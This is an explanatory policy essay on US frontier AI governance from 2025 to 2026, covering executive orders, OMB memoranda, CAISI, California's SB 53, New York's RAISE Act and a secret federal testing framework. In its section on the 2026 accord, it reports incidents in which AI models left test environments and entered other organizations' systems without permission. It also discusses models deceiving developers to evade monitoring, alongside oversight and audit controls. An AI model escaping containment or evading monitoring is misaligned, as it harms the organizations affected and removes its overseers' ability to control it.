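On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its text in the Federal Register (2025) has the steps specific to AI:

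- The president's science adviser, AI and crypto adviser and national security adviser were to "immediately review" everything done under Biden's order.
- They were to identify actions that conflicted with, or might obstruct, a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance".
- Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Until a change was final, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.
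- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI.
- The advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025) described this as an instruction to review and freeze policies from the Biden order, but agencies had to suspend only what the review found to be in conflict. The phrase "consistent with applicable law" also limited the instruction, because an agency cannot drop a finished regulation just because a president asks. There seems to be no public list of what the advisers reviewed or which actions they thought should end.

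### Testing the White House's reasons

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the second order, gave the reasons for revoking Executive Order 14110 that had been missing on 20 January. It also attributed the revocation to the second order, although Order 14110 had been revoked three days earlier.

The main reason given for revoking the order was that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". This wrongly describes the reporting duties, which required developers to share information but not to get permission to train or release a model.

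The White House also referred to burdensome requirements for companies "deploying" AI. Biden's order put almost no duties directly on such companies, but it did push agencies to regulate them. Defense One (2024) cites a finished health regulation that applied nondiscrimination requirements to AI systems. Homeland Security was also supposed to help turn its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure into mandates. The charge of excessive regulation therefore fits what agencies might have done later better than the duties developers actually had.

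Another reason was that AI should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order had a civil rights agenda, and whether this counts as bias is a political judgment. But Biden addressed the civil rights requirements to agencies, and none of them specified what a developer's model should output. The order's definition of red-teaming mentioned "discriminatory outputs", so there was some overlap with safety testing, but none of the four topics on which developers initially had to report test results concerned discrimination. An administration that disliked the equity provisions could have removed them and kept the reporting requirement.

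The claim that the order threatened American technological leadership is the hardest to test. The White House did not name a model that the order had delayed or a company that had left the country. The Washington Times (2025) noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model on the day of the revocation and described it as equal to OpenAI's. The release showed how close the competition was, but it did not show that quarterly paperwork for a few large companies had slowed anyone down. The newspaper also quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who attributed the order to "AI doomers & decels", meaning people who fear AI or want to slow it.

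### What ended and what remained

Because Biden's order had drawn on many different powers, the revocation affected its parts differently.

| Legal basis | Example | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The order alone | Unfinished instructions to agencies, such as mandating the infrastructure guidelines | Ended at once |
| A statute the order invoked | BIS's power to demand information under the DPA | The power remained, but BIS no longer had instructions to use it for AI |
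| A finished regulation under another statute | The health nondiscrimination rule | None, unless the agency repealed or changed the rule |
| A statute requiring guidance | OMB's memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI | None until OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
| An agency's general powers | NIST's published guidance; the AI Safety Institute | The guidance stayed available; the commerce secretary renamed the institute in June 2025 |
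| A separate presidential document | The October 2024 national security memorandum | Placed under review |
| Consent | The institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | None, as long as both sides wanted to continue |

NIST's guidance survived easily because it had never been binding, and developers could go on using or ignoring it as before.

Many AI duties for agencies also remained. In September 2025, GAO listed 94 government-wide requirements that were current as of July, drawn from five statutes, six executive orders and three sets of guidance. Two of the orders were issued by Trump in 2019 and 2020 and left in place by Biden. These requirements applied to agencies, and no federal duty on developers had replaced the one that ended.

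### A memorandum that Congress had required

OMB's M-24-10 is the clearest example of work under the order that continued because a statute also required it. The AI in Government Act of 2020, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI within 270 days, or by 23 September 2021. OMB issued M-24-10 two and a half years late, in March 2024, after Biden's order had set a new deadline.

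The Act also requires OMB to update the memorandum within two years, and every two years after that for a decade. The first update was therefore due by 28 March 2026. OMB replaced M-24-10 earlier, in April 2025, because Trump's order of 23 January set a 60-day deadline, which OMB missed by ten days. The Act still made it difficult for OMB to withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it.

Footnotes in two OMB memoranda show how the legal basis for the guidance changed. The footnote in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cites two statutes and describes Biden's order as "directing the publication of this memorandum". The equivalent footnote in its replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), cites the same two statutes but omits Biden's order and states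 that the 2020 Act "required the issuance of this memorandum".

The second statute, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, supports two other parts of the system. It requires agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services to keep inventories of their AI uses and, where practicable, publish them. It also requires OMB to have a means of ensuring that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and to update it at least every two years. This requirement made it hard to drop the purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, without a successor, and OMB replaced it with M-25-22. The inventories also continued, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the 2022 Act as their authority. Congress limited both duties to about five years, so they expire around the end of 2027 unless it renews them.

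The statutes required a memorandum, but they do not account for everything in it. Some of the equity content came from Congress, since the 2020 Act asks OMB to recommend ways of removing barriers to AI while protecting civil rights, and to identify best practices for reducing discriminatory bias. M-24-10 went further by making agencies stop using AI that failed its minimum practices. When a commenter questioned OMB's power to do this, OMB (2024) replied that both statutes supported it, relying partly on a clause in the 2022 Act about "any other issue or concern" that OMB's director considers relevant. This is a weak basis for such a strong rule. OMB nevertheless kept the rule under Trump in M-25-21, which tells agencies to stop using a high-impact system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

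Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares OMB's old and new memoranda and finds the continuity "more striking than the change". Agencies kept their chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories. They still had to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and allow for human intervention. OMB merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories of AI into one. Its list of examples no longer included election infrastructure or the copying of a person's likeness without consent.

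The tone changed more than the structure. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". It also moved the compliance deadline from 1 December 2024, the date set by M-24-10, to April 2026. Although the two documents had similar wording, this was a significant concession because it gave agencies 16 more months to run systems that might not meet the minimum practices.

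### From AISI to CAISI

Congress had not created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) by statute, so a commerce secretary could remake or close it without congressional approval. On 3 June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month.

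The US AI Safety Institute never had the power to limit innovators. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick nevertheless complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

The new mission kept the core of the old one. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". AISI had already tested for the first two. Lutnick also told CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden behavior, and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. These tasks reflected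 the administration's rivalry with China and its dislike of foreign regulation.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed what MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition. MacKenzie's reading is closer to the text on cyber and biological testing, but Carvao has the better case on risks that nobody can yet demonstrate. Lutnick's list leaves out models that evade human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The words "such as" would let CAISI study that danger, but an agency told to concentrate on demonstrable risks has less reason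 to look for early signs of others.

### Whether developers reported and tested less

The compulsory reports probably stopped. BIS is known to have sent only one survey to AI developers, in January 2024, and there is no public sign of another after the revocation. BIS could have sent one without announcing it, since such information is generally confidential under the DPA. But it had little reason to, because it no longer had instructions to collect the reports and the president had called them onerous.

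Testing with the government continued. In June 2025 Lutnick did not mention the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that September both companies described continuing work with CAISI, and OpenAI credited CAISI's testers with finding security flaws in one of its agents. The companies had their own reasons to continue, since government specialists can find problems that a company's staff miss, and some know classified facts about weapons that private testers do not. Most leading developers had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety information with governments. TIME had predicted on that basis that repeal might have no immediate effect on national security.

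Nobody outside government can properly measure how the revocation changed companies' reporting, because the Commerce Department never published how many companies had reported or what they had told it. Developers' public accounts of their tests are a poor substitute, since the order never required them and developers decide what to include. The companies that cooperated before January 2025 are also the most likely to have cooperated afterward, so the revocation mattered more for developers that preferred to tell the government nothing. Biden's order had instructed the Bureau of Industry and Security to make those developers report, but for the rest of 2025 officials relied on them to report voluntarily unless the government chose to use the Defense Production Act again.

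## 2025 to 2026: new executive orders and state frontier AI laws

California was the first state to write part of Executive Order 14110 into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the order. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Trump tried to stop states from passing such laws, but in June 2026 he signed his own order on testing frontier models.

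### What California and New York require

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same threshold and wording as in Biden's order. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had used the same number along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Commerce Department's proposed rule left open whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold, but SB 53 adds them to the original training run. A model that stays below 10^26 operations in each stage but passes it in total is therefore a frontier model under California law.

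Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model by the time it is released and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They also must not punish employees who warn officials of a catastrophic risk.

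Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and use outside evaluators. They must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. These closely match the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

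New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after the sponsors agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with California's law.

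| | Order 14110 and the proposed reporting rule | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Planned training runs | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Computing clusters | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
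| Safety incidents | No separate duty | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Who sees the information | The Commerce Department | Mostly the public, with some reports to the state | Mostly the public, with some reports to a new state office |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked; rule never finalized | Took effect 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 |

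The state laws kept the order's threshold and list of dangers but changed its purpose. Biden wanted officials to be told confidentially about training runs before they happened. California mostly requires companies to tell the public what precautions they take, and it learns little about models that are still being planned. This is partly because a state can do less with advance notice. California has no army to supply and no intelligence agencies that could act on an early warning of a dangerous training run.

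SB 53 also repeats a weakness of the order's red-teaming duty. It sets no minimum standard for a company's framework, so a developer could promise little and still comply. But a company that promises serious testing and then skips it breaks the law, which was not true under the voluntary commitments of July 2023. The maximum fine is $1 million, a hundred times the maximum under the Defense Production Act but only 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

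The larger problem with SB 53 is its threshold. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fell below it, so the law would not have required the company to give California release reports for them. Biden's order let the commerce secretary lower the threshold, but California's legislature has to amend the statute to do so. SB 53 does require the state's technology department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

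### Trump's order against state AI laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws through legislation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025.

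A president cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, and so can a federal regulation with a proper basis in statute, or a court can strike it down. The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) therefore works through lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
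- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a federal law to replace the state ones, leaving alone state rules on child safety, datacenters and the state's own use of AI.

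The order describes only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not address a model's opinions or outputs, so the complaint about "ideological bias" does not apply to them. They are more exposed to the order's instruction to the commerce secretary to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

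The other legal arguments look weak against frontier safety laws. The attorney general may argue that existing federal regulations override a state law, but no federal regulation covers frontier developers' safety reports. The Commerce Department proposed one in 2024, but it lost its purpose when Trump revoked Biden's order. A final rule might have given the Justice Department a basis for that argument. The task force may also claim that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. That claim became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

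The instruction to the Federal Communications Commission could lead to a national reporting duty for AI developers, which is odd for an administration that had called Biden's reporting duties onerous. The commission regulates communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and a developer could reasonably ask which statute gives it power over AI models.

The order did not stop either frontier law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order. It is unclear how far the Justice Department has got with lawsuits, or whether any state has lost broadband money. In March 2026 the administration published a National Policy Framework for AI with recommendations to Congress. The framework would directly override the state laws only if Congress passed a statute based on it, and Congress had refused a moratorium the previous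 summer. The order may still have discouraged other states from passing laws, but this would be hard to detect.

### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could hack computer systems. The company gave it to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws.

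In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first.

The White House also drafted an executive order. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Mythos had partly inspired it. The draft provided for a 90-day government preview of new models, according to giga.law's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, which summarizes reporting by the Washington Post. In late May, Trump called off the signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. CBS News reported that he said "I didn't like certain aspects of it" and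 worried that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement. The Washington Times (2026) described the signing as quiet. The revision shortened the preview from 90 days to 30, and the final text says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or clearance before release.

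Mythos visibly influenced Order 14409. Anthropic had decided that some models should go to defenders before everyone else, and the order lets developers work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order's focus on hacking also makes more sense as a response to Mythos than as a general policy on dangerous AI.

### How Orders 14110 and 14409 compare

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the text of the new order. The table compares the new order's provisions on frontier models with those in Biden's order.

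| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, with a public threshold | Classified tests of a model's hacking ability |
| Duty | Mandatory reports once the Commerce Department asked for them | None; developers may give the government access for up to 30 days |
| When the government learns of a model | Before and during training | When the developer offers it |
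| Lead agencies | Commerce, with Energy for some testing tools | Treasury, Defense (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security |
| Scope of risk | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Legal authority for company duties | Defense Production Act; IEEPA for cloud companies | None needed, because companies take part by consent |
| Publicity | Thresholds and topics public; companies' answers confidential | Tests classified; framework unpublished |

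The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which did most of the technical work under Biden's order, is only one of several bodies to be consulted.

The 30-day window is narrower than some accounts suggested. It comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who may receive it well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part.

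The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from safety, meaning making AI follow human values, toward security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It says the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also raises the concern that government files on advanced models would attract attackers, an objection Republicans had made to Biden's reports in 2024.

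A test of abilities can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss, but it comes too late to give officials notice of a training run. The two approaches would have worked well together, since officials could have used compute reports to identify which developers to watch and tests to find out what the finished models could do.

Order 14409 also gave agencies tasks that do not depend on developers' cooperation. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies could share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Homeland Security also had 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian government networks. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate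 memorandum telling defense and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models more quickly.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. The White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through the document with a group of large technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies choosing to take part would learn the details. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), this left other companies, researchers and allied governments guessing how a central part of American AI policy would work.

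Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, based on their accounts, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a secure environment, limit their own employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged the companies to hand over models close to their final form.

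If that account is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. Its "national security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's tests of hacking ability do not cover. It also excludes open models, an exclusion that has no basis in the order's text. This leaves a considerable gap because nobody can recall an open model after release, so a review before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one.

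The table shows how the rules would apply to four hypothetical models. The entries for Order 14110 assume that the Commerce Department had asked for reports, and those for SB 53 assume a developer with revenue above $500 million.

| Model | Order 14110 | SB 53 | August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, 3 × 10^26 operations, very good at hacking | Must report | Full duties | May offer it for review |
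| Closed, 7 × 10^25 operations, equally good at hacking | No report | No duties for this model | May offer it for review |
| Open, 3 × 10^26 operations, equally good at hacking | Must report | Full duties | Excluded |
| Closed biology model, 5 × 10^23 operations | Must report | No duties for this model | Unclear |

Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) says that industry representatives commented on a draft of the framework, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version in August, so they had to rely on memory. That version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model caused before its release. A breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had drawn attention to the omission.

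Critics on both the left and the right objected to the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition wanted the document published and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and hackers could learn from them. The case for hiding which kinds of model the framework covers, or how long a review takes, seems much weaker. Critics had also accused Biden's order of favoring large companies, but that order was public, so small companies could read it.

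On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. A week later, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

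Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the framework secret regulation that decides which models companies can release. The published order does not support this, since it creates no power to block a release. But companies may not feel free to refuse a request from officials who also buy their products and can investigate them. Outsiders cannot judge how much pressure the framework puts on companies without reading it.

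### The accord and the task force

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents that summer.

Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should assess those controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the whole process and make sure that problems get fixed.

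The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Vice President JD Vance welcomed the preference for working with companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

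Four of the six companies had also signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in July 2023. The new accord goes further in one respect, by calling for an outside auditor of a company's controls and a board committee to receive the results. It mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. For now, the Federal Trade Commission might bring a deceptive practices complaint against a company that signed and did nothing, but this would be an indirect way to enforce a two-page document full of general terms.

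The executive order that Trump signed the same day replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official federal usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It does not change what developers must do, and statutes keep their old wording unless Congress changes it.

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government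 should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Those subjects are close to the three dangers in Biden's order, including models escaping human control, which Order 14409 left out.

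The task force also plans to bring back reporting to the government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

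California's law would not necessarily fill this gap. SB 53 requires developers to report most kinds of incident only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a developer whose model broke into another company's computers during a test, without deceiving or hurting anyone, would not have to tell the state. Most of the 2026 incidents were of that kind. A federal reporting system could therefore be useful even in California, if companies used it.

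The government's testing center, formerly the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of the Commerce Department, but officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on 8 November. This might help the center's findings reach people who can act on them, but it also raises doubts about whether its staff could publish an unwelcome result about a company the president favors.

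### The suspension of an Anthropic model

The government also compelled a company to act at least once in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's July report on Order 14409, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The report lists this among the administration's "other approaches", separate from the order, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

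The report does not identify the model, the date of the suspension or the legal authority for it. The Congressional Research Service published the report on 9 July 2026, so the suspension must have come before then. The description fits Claude Mythos Preview, but it also fits the related models that Anthropic launched on 9 June.

Order 14409 cannot have been the legal basis for the suspension by itself, because its framework is voluntary. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden relied on, lets the government demand information but not switch off a product. Export controls are a more likely basis, since they can restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. IEEPA is also more likely, if the president tied the model to a declared emergency. Either would fit a suspension aimed at foreign users better than one covering Americans. The administration could also have relied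 on its influence as a customer, in which case "required" would overstate its legal power.

Whatever the authority was, the suspension went further than anything in section 4.2 of Biden's order, which gave officials no power over releases. The Trump administration made a company withdraw access to a model within 18 months of Trump revoking that order as an example of onerous government control.

### Federal bills in December 2026

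Congress is not known to have passed any statute putting general safety duties on frontier developers by early December 2026. The proposals range from reporting and testing to a ban.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to the subjects of Order 14110. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would set up transparency and assessment frameworks for frontier models, along with security testing. In July its sponsors were still circulating it as a discussion draft and had not formally introduced it, and there is no clear sign that it has advanced since. The Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.

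Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a stricter bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill uses the same computing threshold as Biden's order, which did not require government testing.

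Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, which suggests the full bill has little chance of passing in this one.

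These bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The six companies in the White House accord have accepted that laws may eventually be needed but have not committed to supporting any particular bill.

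## How executive orders and statutes compare in durability, speed and force

Because Order 14110 was an executive order, Trump needed only a signature to revoke it. But most executive orders are never revoked, so the form alone does not explain why this one ended. The common view that a statute with the same content would have lasted assumes that Congress would have passed it and that a hostile president would have enforced it.

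### How long executive orders last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, using survival analysis to estimate how an order's risk of revocation changes over time. Thrower theorized that presidents are more likely to revoke an order if they disagree with the president who signed it. The theory also predicted that orders signed under divided government would last longer, because a president who faces an opposing Congress tends to write more moderate ones. The results supported the theory.

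Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected errors in the data and extended them to early 2021. Of roughly 6,500 orders, presidents had revoked about 1,600, or a quarter. Some of Thrower's results could change direction depending on which other variables were in the model. The most robust result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

Lowande and Poznansky also found that presidents revoked 21 percent of the orders that moved, released or set aside government property or staff, against 30 percent of other orders. Revoking an order that moves property doesn't always reverse its effects. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles and some other military equipment from police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the military had already scrapped most of the equipment. Order 14110 mostly called for reports,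 plans and guidance, so it belonged to the group that is easier to undo.

The simplest version of their model gives a rough idea of how exposed it was. Take an easily undone order, signed under divided government and inherited by a president of the other party whose own party controls Congress. The model's log-odds of revocation in the next term are

−2.395 + 0.518 + 1.455 − 0.979 = −1.401,

which is a probability of about 20 percent. On the pattern of the previous 80 years, then, Order 14110 had about a four in five chance of surviving Trump's second term.

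That pattern no longer holds. In *Biden in Action*, Woolley and Peters (2021) counted the earlier orders that recent presidents revoked in roughly their first 100 days: 5 for George W. Bush, 9 for Obama, 13 for Trump in 2017 and 67 for Biden. According to the American Presidency Project's *Donald Trump-II* (2025), Trump had revoked 111 earlier directives, including memoranda and proclamations, by 16 April 2025, all but five of them from Biden's term. The Washington Times (2026) found that 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders had been revoked within a year.

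Older counts vary widely, partly because researchers define reversals differently. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) has the lowest figure. It covers only reversals by later presidents, and its highest total for any president is 64, so it cannot include all of the roughly 360 orders that Reagan revoked at once in 1986. Reagan's White House called those orders obsolete or inactive, an example of how an order can go unrevoked for decades without having any effect. *Between Two Fires*, a later paper on when presidents alter orders, also gives figures for amendments.

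| Source | Orders covered | Share revoked or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Good Authority | 4,244, from Truman to Obama | 12% |
| Lowande and Poznansky | About 6,500, from 1937 to early 2021 | About 25% |
| *Between Two Fires* | All issued from 1949 to 2013 | 31%, and 50% altered in some way |
| The Washington Times | Biden's 162 | 64% after one year |

### Orders that outlasted a change of party

Some important orders have survived several changes of party. Reagan's 1981 Executive Order 12333 still sets the basic rules for the intelligence agencies, though George W. Bush rewrote much of it in 2008. Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to send their significant regulations to the White House for review. Bush amended it, Obama canceled Bush's amendments, Biden added his own, and Trump canceled Biden's in January 2025. All four kept the original order, presumably because it gives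 any president control over what agencies do.

Trump's first-term AI orders, 13859 on research and 13960 on agencies' use of AI, also stayed in force under Biden, even though he revoked Trump's orders at a record rate. Neither order imposed duties on private companies or addressed anything the parties were fighting about.

Order 14110 was more exposed to revocation because it combined reporting duties with civil rights provisions, and Republicans objected to both. A narrower order on frontier models might have had a better chance of surviving, but probably not a good one, since Republicans in Congress attacked the reporting duties before they said much about equity.

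### How long statutes last

Statutes are harder to remove, but they are not permanent. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead used survival analysis to study major repeals between 1877 and 2012, in research summarized by LSE (2015). They found that repeals come in bursts, when the majority party is united and has just taken power after a long time in the minority.

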